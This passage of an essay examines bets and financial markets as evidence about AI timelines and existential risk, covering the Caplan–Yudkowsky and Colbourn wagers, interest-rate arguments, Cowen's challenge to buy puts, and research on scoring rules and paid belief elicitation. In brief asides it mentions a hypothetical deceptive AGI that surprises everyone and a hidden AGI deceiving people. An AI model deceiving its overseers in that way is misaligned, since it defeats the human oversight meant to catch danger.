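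Barnett changed his forecast more than Caplan did. After losing to Tomás B. and Helm-Burger, he said that his median date for AI that "radically transform[s] the human condition" had moved from about 2070 to 2047. One reader argued that he should accept the original post's range of 2025 to 2029, because he had conceded almost three years early. Barnett disagreed because he thought regulation or war could delay the effects of very impressive software, and the seven feats had tested only the software.

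The bet was only one of several reasons for the change. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that he had underestimated how much models improve with scale and how quickly companies could raise their spending. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037 and noticed that almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates.

Barnett later argued for short timelines against Ege Erdil, his colleague at Epoch AI. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected American economic growth to exceed 5% a year by around 2035–2040, while Erdil expected this around 2055–2060. Although they differed by about twenty years on the question most of these bets are meant to settle, they and Besiroglu wrote the 2025 essay that dismissed Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe.

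## Betting on the end of the world

The bets so far were about what AI can do or how it affects the economy. A bet on extinction can't work the same way. Suppose Dan bets Gita $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030. If he is wrong, he owes her $100, and if he is right, nobody will be left to pay him. He can only lose, so he should refuse the bet even if he is certain of catastrophe, and an outsider learns nothing about his beliefs from his refusal.

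In an *end-of-world bet*, the sceptic pays first. Gita gives Dan money now, and he repays a larger sum on an agreed date if the world is still there. If he is right, he gets to use her money and never has to repay it.

### Caplan's hundred dollars

Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation since 2017, unless AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that we live in a simulation or that a hidden AGI is deceiving everyone.

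Suppose Yudkowsky spends the $100 immediately, ignores interest and will certainly repay if the world survives. If *p* is the chance that AI ends the world by the deadline, the two men break even when

(1 − *p*) × $200 = $100

which means *p* is 50%. But $200 in 2030 is worth less than $200 in 2017. At a real interest rate of 2% (2% above inflation), $100 grows to about $129 in thirteen years, so the condition becomes

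(1 − *p*) × $200 = $129

and *p* is about 35%.

This figure depends on what the early money is worth to Yudkowsky. At 2% interest, the promise to pay $200 costs about $155 in 2017 money, so he loses $55 if the world survives. If it ends, he has gained $100. Let *v* be the value to him of a dollar spent before the end, compared with a dollar in a world that survives. He breaks even when

*p* × $100 × *v* = (1 − *p*) × $55

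If *v* is 1, this gives 35% again. If he can't think of much to buy and *v* is one half, he needs *p* to be at least 52%. If he has an urgent use for the money and *v* is 2, 21% is enough.

Caplan must also consider that Yudkowsky might not pay. If he sees a 90% chance of repayment in a surviving world, he should give up $100 of spending only when he puts *p* below about 28%. One of Caplan's readers suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his belief in catastrophe. That seems plausible, because someone who expects to be dead by 2030 has little reason to save for a bill due that year.

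Another reader, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. This is a serious problem for inferring beliefs from the bet. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 4% above inflation. He would owe about $167 in 2030, and he would not have to repay it if the world ended first. The bank's terms would therefore be better than Caplan's whether Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 1% or 99%.

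The same applies to Caplan if he would otherwise have saved the $100, because savings would be as worthless after the end of the world as an unpaid bet. He recognised this and described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in thirteen years.

Yudkowsky's explanation also makes the bet a poor guide to his beliefs. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning. He thought it would be funny to use Caplan's luck to save the world, and warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He admitted that people might infer something from his choice of date, because 2030 had seemed like the latest he could reasonably ask for the world to last.

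A smaller and older bet was closer to what Yudkowsky believes. One of Caplan's readers reported that in 2008 he had paid Yudkowsky $10, and that Yudkowsky would pay him $1,000 in 2008 dollars if someone built an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world was not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to gain only if he put the chance of both happening below 1%. The bet has no deadline, so it doesn't matter when such an AI arrives. The bet concerns what happens afterwards, which Yudkowsky claims to understand.

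### Colbourn's two bets

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all* (Grilo, 2024) describes a 2024 bet between Vasco Grilo, who put the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year, and Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom if it arrived. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US consumer price inflation, in January 2028, which Grilo plans to give to an animal welfare charity.

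Grilo compared this with leaving his money in shares, which he assumed would return 5% a year after inflation. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, €10,000 would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or about 1.20. Since full repayment would double it, he needed to expect at least

1.20 / 2 = 60%

of the repayment. With these figures, Colbourn breaks even at a 40% chance of doom. He told commenters that he saw about a 50% chance of getting through the next five years. If the risk is spread evenly, that means about a 40% chance of doom within 3.67 years, so the bet was almost exactly fair by his own estimate. He said he would have preferred a five-year term but made an exception to get the bet done.

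Commenters told Colbourn that he could have done better by borrowing. He couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, but he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%. On €10,000 he would have owed roughly €14,200 by January 2028, well below the €20,000 plus inflation he owes Grilo. He replied that the rate might rise, that he might lose his collateral, and that his major motive was to signal his concern. One commenter disliked this because bets become a worse guide to what people believe if they publicly accept bad terms for the attention. Colbourn disagreed that the terms were bad. He thought his investments would more than double by the deadline if the world survived, and that €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than €20,000 in 2028.

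That second reason would justify the bet at almost any probability of doom by 2027. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 could also accept Grilo's terms because they thought campaigners needed money now.

Colbourn's readers also pointed out a problem with collateral. If Grilo had insisted that Colbourn lock up €20,000 as security, Colbourn could have done better by giving €10,000 of it to PauseAI and keeping the rest. But without security, Grilo has to trust someone who doubts he will ever have to pay. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 with a building as security, which the owner could keep using in the meantime. This would solve the problem in principle, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract.

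Colbourn has since bet with Caplan as well. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Colbourn $250, and that Colbourn will pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Caplan wrote that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017. He called the terms much better for him than those of his bet with Yudkowsky, because he would double his money in under four years instead of thirteen. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky needed to expect about a 5% risk each year that the world would end to break even, and Colbourn needs to expect about 16%.

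All three dated bets are still open. If the world survives, that will favour the sceptics only slightly. Someone who gave a 35% chance of doom by 2030 gave survival a 65% chance, while a sceptic who was certain of survival gave it 100%. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic by a ratio of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5 to 1.

### A bet on growth instead of survival

A survival bet tests the date of catastrophe, but Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more about what would happen before it. In 2021 Christiano proposed a bet on whether the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four years, enough to make it about 46% larger. If it did, Christiano could collect as soon as the four years were over. Yudkowsky expected much slower growth, but he could hardly win until catastrophe was near, because the fast growth might still come before then.

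Caplan's method would have fixed this. Christiano could have paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, to be repaid with a premium after the first four-year run of such growth. If the world ended without such a run, Yudkowsky would have kept the money, whenever it ended. If Yudkowsky thought the run had a 20% chance of ever happening and Christiano thought it had a 70% chance, they could have agreed on a repayment of $250, ignoring interest. Yudkowsky would have expected to repay $50 on average, and Christiano would have expected to receive $175. But if growth stayed at 3% for fifty years, Christiano would have gone without his $100 all that time, and the bet would not have shown either man to be right.

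### What interest rates imply

Financial markets let people trade on the future without finding someone like Caplan to bet against. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates should reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to die soon also have less reason to save. In both cases, lenders will demand a higher rate.

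In the usual textbook form, the real interest rate is approximately

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth in their consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and *θ* is 1. With no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10% instead, it rises to 11%. If they expect 2% growth but a 5% chance of extinction each year, it rises to 8%.

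Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. If investors are wrong, a believer can profit by betting against long-term bonds. A bond that pays $100 after thirty years is worth about $55 at a rate of 2% but only $23 at 5%, so someone who sells it short at 2% makes $32 if other investors come to share her view and the rate rises to 5%. If they never do, she still gains by borrowing at a low rate and spending the money before the end. But in practice brokers keep the proceeds of a short sale as security, so she has the same problem as Colbourn.

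The argument works better for fast growth than for extinction. A 20% chance of extinction spread over thirty years adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the annual interest rate, which government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide. Even a 50% chance adds only 2.3 points. Expectations of a boom also push rates up, so a high rate wouldn't show whether investors expected extinction, as Yudkowsky does, or a boom.

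Economists also disagree about how strongly rates should respond. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the objection that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If people expect to get more of what they already buy, saving would be less attractive. But if they expect new and better goods, such as a cure for dementia, they might save more to be able to afford them. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that households that are wealthier when transformative AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. In this model, competition for wealth beforehand raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% otherwise. Low rates would then be stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but only if investors also expect wealth to bring this control.

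### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen has asked for years why people who expect catastrophe don't bet on falling share prices. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he lists ten answers he has heard and calls them "first-order wrong". He recommends spending a small part of one's wealth on *puts*, contracts that pay out if prices fall below a certain level. The buyer can lose only what she paid. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them. He suspects people don't buy them because, deep down, they don't think AI will be that bad.

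One reply is that people who worry that AI will end the world expect a boom first. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, says that people worried about AI mostly gave him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares. They expect AI to become enormously powerful and then, with some probability, to kill everyone, and he thinks the first expectation matters more to an investor. Investors would have reason to sell if they thought AI was a bubble. *The end times portfolio is long*, an essay partly reprinted as *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion with a model of bonds, AI shares and other shares. A higher chance of doom in the model leads people to spend more now, but it doesn't change how they divide what they still invest.

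Cowen answers that people can both hold shares and buy puts. He also points out that shares tend to earn a normal return even for someone whose theory is wrong, so owning Nvidia is little evidence for a belief in catastrophe. He is right about that, because profits from Nvidia shares support the prediction that AI would become important, which most optimists also made.

His case for puts depends on the market crashing before a catastrophe, while he can still collect. Suppose, with invented figures, that $5,000 buys one-year puts that pay $100,000 if the market halves, and that ordinary crashes of this size happen in 4% of years. The average payout is then $4,000. Now suppose Dan puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% a year. If every catastrophe starts with a crash that lets him collect, his expected payout is $7,000 and he should buy. If only one in three does, it is $5,000 and he breaks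 even on average. If none does, he expects to lose $1,000 a year, whatever probability he gives to catastrophe.

Many worried people say there will be no such period. Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) describes a conference debate in which they insisted that a deceptive AGI would surprise everyone. Cowen thinks this is absurd, because they already see the danger. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he asks why they are so sure of their view if they expect the coming evidence to convince nobody else.

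Someone who expects AI to end the world may still have no reason to bet on it. They can be convinced by an argument that most investors reject, and expect no new data to change investors' minds before the end. Similarly, an engineer who had spotted the fault in Ariane 5 beforehand could still have expected calm markets until the launch. Her belief would have rested on software that others could have checked. Dan's position is weaker if he can't point to anything similar, but his failure to buy puts doesn't weaken it. The blog Strange Loop Canon at first doubted such excuses, but came to accept that people who expect a sudden, undetectable end have nothing to trade. It also calls their belief unfalsifiable.

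Uncertainty about dates is a weaker excuse for not betting. Cowen says people can keep renewing short contracts. This works if they expect trouble within a few years, but the cost adds up over a longer wait. At $5,000 a year, someone who waits twenty years has spent $100,000 before any payout, and may only ever collect on a crash unrelated to AI. Dan can therefore reasonably refuse on these grounds if he puts most of the risk after 2040, but not if he says doom is more likely than not by 2030.

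### When a refusal says something about belief

Most worried people have a simpler reason to refuse Caplan's terms, which is that they don't expect the world to end so soon. In the project that brought sceptics and concerned participants together in 2023, the median concerned participant finished with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. She would lose money on average by accepting a bet that breaks even at 50% by 2030. Terms that suited her would hardly look like a bet. Suppose she puts the chance of doom over the next four years at 5% and the real interest rate is 2%. A fair repayment on $100 would be

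$100 × 1.02⁴ / 0.95 ≈ $114

or about 3.3% a year above inflation. Many people pay more than that on a car loan.

Caplan thinks that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow as much as they could to enjoy their last years. This would be sensible for someone who was certain, but anyone less sure has to consider that heavy borrowing would leave them poor if the world survives. For example, a woman might expect the same income this decade and next, be able to borrow without interest, and get equal satisfaction from each doubling of her spending. If she sees a 50% chance that the next decade won't happen, she should spend about a third more than her income this decade. If she sees a 20% chance, she should spend only about 11% more. An outsider would have trouble noticing that, especially if she funded it by paying less into her pension.

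Expecting everyone to die soon is a poor reason to turn down money today, though other people object that money will then be no use. Their objection is a good reason to ignore profits that arrive in the final week. Cowen suggests using trading profits to relieve suffering in Somalia for a few years. Someone who raises funds for AI safety has an even clearer use for early money, so she can't consistently call it useless. She might still refuse it because she doesn't want her organisation to owe twice as much later.

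Limits on borrowing explain why few people bet large sums. Banks don't lend against a forecast, and Colbourn had no stable income to show them. But people don't need a loan to accept $250 from Caplan. For a sum that small, the effort of negotiating and the embarrassment of having to pay up in public may better explain why people decline.

A refusal is evidence of weak belief mainly when someone has named a high probability and an early date, the terms are better than any loan they could get, and they give no other reason. Even then, it may be weak evidence. Suppose 95% of people who exaggerate their fears would refuse such an offer, and 80% of sincere people would refuse it too, because they dislike debt or don't want the trouble. A refusal then favours exaggeration by only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. An acceptance favours sincerity by 0.20 / 0.05, or 4 to 1, though less if the person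 wanted publicity, as Colbourn did.

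## Whether money makes stated beliefs more honest or accurate

What an outsider can learn from an accepted or refused bet depends on how money affects what people say. Money might make people report what they believe instead of what sounds good. It might make them think harder, which would improve the beliefs themselves. A person's willingness to bet might also reveal how strongly she believes something. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true without the others. For example, someone can think hard and report honestly but still be wrong, and someone with a firm belief may refuse to bet because she dislikes gambling.

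### A tax on bullshit

In 2012 the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model favoured Barack Obama's re-election by between 3 and 4 to 1, offered one of his critics a bet. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which carried his blog, disapproved. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended Silver in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), arguing that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest person. Suppose a pundit says he is 90% sure of something and stakes $90 against $10. He expects to break even if he really is 90% sure, but to lose $40 if he is only 50% sure.

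In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok wrote that betting makes people think more carefully and speak more precisely. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) points out that pundits can say unemployment will stay high "for years", but two people who bet on it have to agree on how many years. They would have to agree on that even if they were only keeping score, so the precision doesn't depend on the money.

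Robin Hanson also thought that people would make fewer insincere claims if their listeners respected bets. But in his Overcoming Bias post *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, he asked why so few groups respect them. People now bet mostly on sports, where a bet shows loyalty to a team, so offering to bet on anything else can also look like a show of loyalty. It can also look hostile, impulsive or greedy. Hanson suspected that his own campaigning for bets had long kept him from analysing this.

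Tyler Cowen goes further and compares small personal bets to cheering for a team. To find out what someone really thinks, he would look at whom they married, how much they spend and how they use their time. By that standard, a programmer who gives up a large salary to work on AI safety has staked more than anyone in a public AI wager. But a career choice doesn't show how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, since either a 5% or a 50% chance could justify the move. Tabarrok similarly objects to inferring beliefs from investments, because the world has far more possible futures than assets to trade.

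### Belief as a price

Some philosophers have tied belief to betting much more closely. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey called betting odds a basically sound but inexact measure of how strongly someone believes something. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, went further and identified the strength of the belief with the odds. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an AI proves a certain theorem by 2030. If Gita would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 30 cents, then on his view her degree of belief is 30%.

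This definition gives people a reason to keep their beliefs consistent. If Dan would pay 60 cents for a ticket on the proof and another 60 cents for a ticket against it, someone can sell him both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so he loses 20 cents whatever happens.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that beliefs can't be the same thing as betting behaviour. They imagined a Zen monk who has opinions but no preferences about what happens in the world. He may think rain is likely, but he has no reason to bet on it at any odds. Most people do have preferences, and these affect their bets. A person who considers gambling sinful will refuse every bet, and one who enjoys it will accept worse odds than their beliefs justify.

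The offer of a bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. Ramsey noticed this, and Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, work through examples. A man may be confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he bets on it, he may lie awake trying. Other offers carry information. If an engineer at an AI company offers to bet an outsider, at even odds, that the company's next model will pass some test, she should suspect that he has already seen the result and raise her estimate. Her answer then doesn't show what she thought before the offer.

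Another of their examples, taken from Bradley and Leitgeb, involves a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone secretly swaps both sides' banknotes for fakes. A person who knows this still gives heads a 50% chance, but she should refuse to bet on heads at even odds because she could win only worthless paper. A bet on human extinction has the same problem, since the winnings would be worthless if extinction happened.

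Tabarrok's advice to the *New York Times* has a related problem. He proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds Silver published, choose the side at random, and tell him nothing until after the election. The bet would give Silver no reason to favour either candidate, but it would also give him no reason to get the odds right. Suppose he publishes an 80% chance that Obama wins but believes the chance is 60%. If the newspaper spends $80 of his salary on a ticket that pays $100 if Obama wins, he expects to lose $20. If it sells such a ticket on his behalf for $80, he expects to gain $20. The two are equally likely, so on average he neither gains nor loses by misstating the odds.

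Silver's critics could restore the penalty by choosing the side themselves. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe nearly the same arrangement, in which a bookmaker tells the bettor which side she has taken only after she accepts. Even an honest bettor should be wary, because the bookmaker may know something she doesn't.

### Paying for an honest number

A *proper scoring rule* does away with the opponent. It pays a forecaster according to her report and the outcome, and she expects the most money if she reports exactly what she believes. One such rule pays

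$100 × (1 − (outcome − report)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she believes that an AI has a 70% chance of passing an exam. If she reports 70%, she gets $91 if it passes and $51 if it fails, so she expects

0.7 × $91 + 0.3 × $51 = $79

If she reports 90%, she gets either $99 or $19, and expects only $75 on average. If she reports 50%, she gets $75 either way. Many simpler rules don't reward honesty. For instance, if she got $1 for each percentage point she gave to the actual outcome, she would earn $58 on average by honestly reporting 70%, but $70 by falsely claiming certainty.

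The rule assumes that she cares only about the average payment. Suppose instead that she has no other money and is risk-averse, valuing money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. She then does best by reporting about 65%, which gives her either $88 or $58 and narrows the gap between the two payments. This distortion nearly disappears if the payment is small compared with her savings.

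An outside stake can distort her report much more. Suppose she runs a start-up, and each percentage point she adds to her published forecast brings her publicity worth 20 cents. She then does best by reporting 80%, which loses her an expected $1 under the scoring rule but gains her $2 in publicity. If each point brings her $2, she does best by reporting 100%.

Economists tried to solve the problem of risk aversion by rewarding forecasts with chances to win a prize. Under the *binarized scoring rule*, a forecaster who reports 70% gets a 91% chance of a fixed prize if the event happens and a 51% chance if it doesn't, instead of $91 or $51. She either wins the prize or doesn't, so she should maximise her chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk.

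David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested this rule in a laboratory experiment published in 2022. They told participants the exact probability of an event and asked them to report it, so an honest participant only had to repeat a number. Among participants who saw in detail how their reports affected their chances, more than 40% of reports were false, and the false reports tended to be closer to 50% than the true probability was. Participants who were told only that honesty gave them the best chance made fewer false reports, so knowing the details of the incentive made people less honest.

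The payments may explain why. If she believes 70% and reports 60%, her chance of the prize falls from 91% to 84% if the event happens, but rises from 51% to 64% if it doesn't. Gaining 13 points can look worth the risk of losing 7, even though the loss is more than twice as likely by her own estimate. In a 2024 review of such tests, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson concluded that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports. A forecasting platform may therefore get more honest forecasts by telling people that truthful reports give them the best chance of the prize than by showing them the formula.

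### Paying partisans for facts

The best evidence that money can make people more honest comes from surveys about politics. Between 1980 and 1988, American unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5%. When a survey asked about this at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, more than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The Democrats may have believed their answers, or been reluctant to praise Reagan.

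Bullock, Gerber and colleagues ran two experiments for *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In the first, a 2008 national survey, they entered some respondents in a raffle for a gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances of winning. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was about 55% smaller among these respondents than among those with no such incentive. In the second experiment, they paid some participants for correct answers and offered a smaller payment for "don't know", which reduced the gap by about 80%.

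The payment for "don't know" matters because people who know nothing often guess in their party's favour. If a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 30 cents, anyone less than 30% sure of their answer will earn more on average by choosing "don't know". Bullock and colleagues found that people often chose it, so part of the partisan gap came from people who had no belief. In Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), Tabarrok read the experiments as support for his slogan.

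Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked nationally representative samples about unemployment, the federal debt and similar facts. In 2004 they surveyed 618 people and offered a random subset $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 they surveyed 1,511 people, offered a third of them $2 for each correct answer, and showed another third a message saying that accurate answers were really important to the research. Both the money and the message reduced partisan differences by a statistically significant amount. The message offered no money, so people can become more honest or more careful without a financial stake.

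These results don't show whether money makes people more honest or makes them try harder. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers that it must be high because a Republican is president. If someone pays her to be right, she may notice that this is a poor way to guess and look for a better one. Her answer would then improve even though she sincerely believed her first one.

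Some of the partisan gap also remains when people are paid for accuracy. In four later experiments with 3,364 Americans, researchers paid participants to judge correctly whether political headlines were true. The payments reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because participants accepted more true stories that suited the other party. In one of the experiments, participants accepted 38% of such stories without payment and 56% with it. When they could also earn money by identifying stories that their political allies would like, they accepted only 46%. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) reports that Erik Peterson, a political scientist who ran another payment experiment, likewise concluded that the divide is more than insincere cheerleading.

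Someone who bets about AI on a public forum is also rewarded for accuracy and approval. But the political questions had known answers, which some participants could remember or work out, whereas nobody yet knows whether AI will replace most programmers by 2030. Payment might stop a forecaster from exaggerating, or persuade her to admit that she has no idea, but it can't elicit knowledge she doesn't have.

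### Whether higher stakes improve judgement

Money can improve the forecast itself only if extra effort helps. Benjamin Enke and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023) with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some worked for nothing, some for ordinary laboratory payments, and some for more than a month's income. The tasks included problems in which people tend to ignore how common something is to begin with. Students facing the very high stakes took 40% longer, but their answers improved very little or not at all. Effort seems to help most when people already know a method that works but haven't bothered to use it.

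Prediction markets give a more direct comparison. Emile Servan-Schreiber, Justin Wolfers and two colleagues compared a real-money market, TradeSports, with a play-money market, NewsFutures, on 208 American football games in the 2003 season. The markets were about equally accurate, and both did better than nearly all of the almost 2,000 people in a forecasting contest on the same games. The researchers suggested that two effects cancelled out. Real money may give traders more reason to look for information, but it also gives rich people more influence, whereas in a play-money market only people who have predicted well have much to spend.

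Football is a favourable case for play money because fans study the teams anyway. In 2006, Earl Rosenbloom and William Notz found no clear difference in accuracy between real-money and play-money markets on sports, but real-money markets were significantly more accurate on other events. So money might help with questions that few people would research for fun, such as how many chips a factory will ship next year.

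Betting real money doesn't always correct mistakes. According to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*, people could still profit by betting on Joe Biden weeks after he had clearly won the 2020 election. One reason is that correcting a small error may not be profitable. PredictIt, an American market at the time, took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. Someone who paid 95 cents for a ticket on a certain winner would have received $1, kept 99.5 cents after the first fee, and withdrawn about 94.5 cents, which is less than she paid. Small returns are also a problem for bets on the very low probabilities in the AI dispute. A trader who thinks a 3% price should be 0.3% can earn only a few cents on the dollar, and she may have to wait years for it.

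Jason Dana, Pavel Atanasov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers compared people's trades on geopolitical events with their stated beliefs. Before each trade, participants had to say how likely they thought the event was. When the researchers combined these estimates using methods that had worked on earlier forecasts, the results were at least as accurate as the market's prices. Combining the estimates with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the estimates contained information that was missing from the trades.

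### What a person's bets reveal

Bryan Caplan defends a strong version of the claim that bets reveal belief. He writes in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, on Bet On It, that people who refuse to bet at all show that "deep down" they know they don't know what they are talking about.

Sports fans don't always bet according to their beliefs, even when money is available. In two studies described in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, researchers offered college sports fans a free bet that would pay a real $5 if their team lost, and more than 45% refused. They refused because the bet would have felt disloyal. Optimism about their team can't explain the refusals, since even a small chance of $5 is better than nothing. People accepted such bets more readily when the reward was larger. Loyalty can also make people bet too much. Kwabena Donkor of Stanford found that football fans bet more on their own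 teams even when they could see that the odds were against them, according to SIEPR's *What soccer fans can teach us about the rationale*.

A campaigner who has spent years warning about AI might feel the same reluctance to take a bet that pays out if AI turns out to be safe, and an engineer who loves her company's models might refuse to bet on their failure. Famous people have another reason to refuse, which is the number of challenges they get. *Some points on betting* suggests that Cowen, who had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as the post's author, must get an exhausting number. Musk and Yudkowsky could give the same reason for refusing.

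Accepting a bet can be just as hard to interpret, because even a very large stake doesn't guarantee that the bettor believes the odds. In 2023 the investor Balaji Srinivasan bet $1 million that bitcoin, then trading at about $30,000 or less, would be worth more than $1 million within 90 days. *Should you announce your bets publicly?* points out that someone who expected such a rise would have done much better by buying bitcoin. His $1 million would have bought more than thirty. The post concludes that people make such bets to send a signal.

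A bettor can also hide a second bet that offsets the first. Tabarrok describes how the economist Noah Smith bet against two people, who each thought he was being foolish, on terms that meant he couldn't lose. For example, suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030. A bettor could buy it from a sceptic for $30 and sell it to a believer for $50, making $20 whether or not AGI arrived by then. Each opponent would see the bettor betting against them, but neither would learn anything about when the bettor expects AGI.

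A long record is harder to explain away than a single bet. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan accepts that most individual bets show little, but argues that someone who has won 14 out of 14 almost certainly has better judgement than his opponents. However, a bettor chooses which offers to accept. If he takes only bets that any careful person would give him a 90% chance of winning, he has a

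0.9¹⁴ ≈ 23%

chance of winning all fourteen. That still shows some skill, since he has found people willing to offer him bad terms. But it is skill at spotting overconfidence, and someone could have plenty of it without knowing where AI will lead.

### Small stakes and large careers

People choose whether to bet on AI, so the bets they make are a poor guide to what a wider group believes. Suppose forum members' estimates of the probability of AGI by 2030 are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and someone offers a bet that makes sense only for people whose estimate is above 75%. At most a quarter of the members will accept, and their average estimate will be about 87%, although the forum's average is 50%. They are also likely to include many of the members who most overestimate the probability.

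The stakes are usually small compared with everything else that depends on the bettors' opinions. Suppose an engineer at an AI company privately gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, but stakes $500 at even odds that it will. She expects to lose

0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $500 = $300

If she owns $1 million of the company's shares, a rise of 0.03% would cover this. One public bet is unlikely to move the share price, but it might help her get promoted or bring her a paid talk. A sceptical professor can gain in the same way by betting against AGI, if his readers and publishers like scepticism. In 2026 some employees of AI companies own shares worth far more than any stake in a public AI bet, so the money they would lose by betting on a false claim is often too small to matter to them.

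Dishonesty may not be the main problem, though. Few people who have followed Yudkowsky for twenty years think he is pretending to expect catastrophe. If he is sincerely mistaken, a payment that makes people more honest won't correct his view. The outsider mostly wants to know whether that view is accurate, and the evidence that money improves accuracy is much weaker than the evidence that it reduces cheerleading.

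Cowen also fears that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan replies that it would tax false ideas, as well as people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. The duty might also tax a person with an unshareable insight even if she was right, since she can't explain why the criticism she has heard doesn't change her mind. A bet lets her hold her position by risking money on it, if her insight implies something she can bet on.

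Forecasters can also stake their reputations by letting someone publish their scores. The forecasting tournaments that produced the first superforecasters paid participants the same amount whether they were right or wrong. Participants still gave careful forecasts, probably because they enjoyed the work and cared about their scores. An AI researcher may mind a bad public score more than losing $500. She also doesn't need to find an opponent for each question, so she can publish fifty probabilities in the time it takes to negotiate one bet.

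Published scores also tempt forecasters to exaggerate their confidence if only the winner gets attention. Suppose a hundred forecasters believe that an event has a 70% chance, and ninety-nine report 70%. If the last one reports 70% too, she ties with everyone. If she reports 100%, she has a 70% chance of getting the best score, and if the event doesn't happen, hardly anyone will remember that she came last. The scoring rule is still proper, but she is trying to come first rather than maximise her expected score. Long lists of questions make this strategy less attractive, because someone who keeps claiming certainty will eventually be badly wrong. Organisers can reduce the temptation further by publishing everyone's full record.
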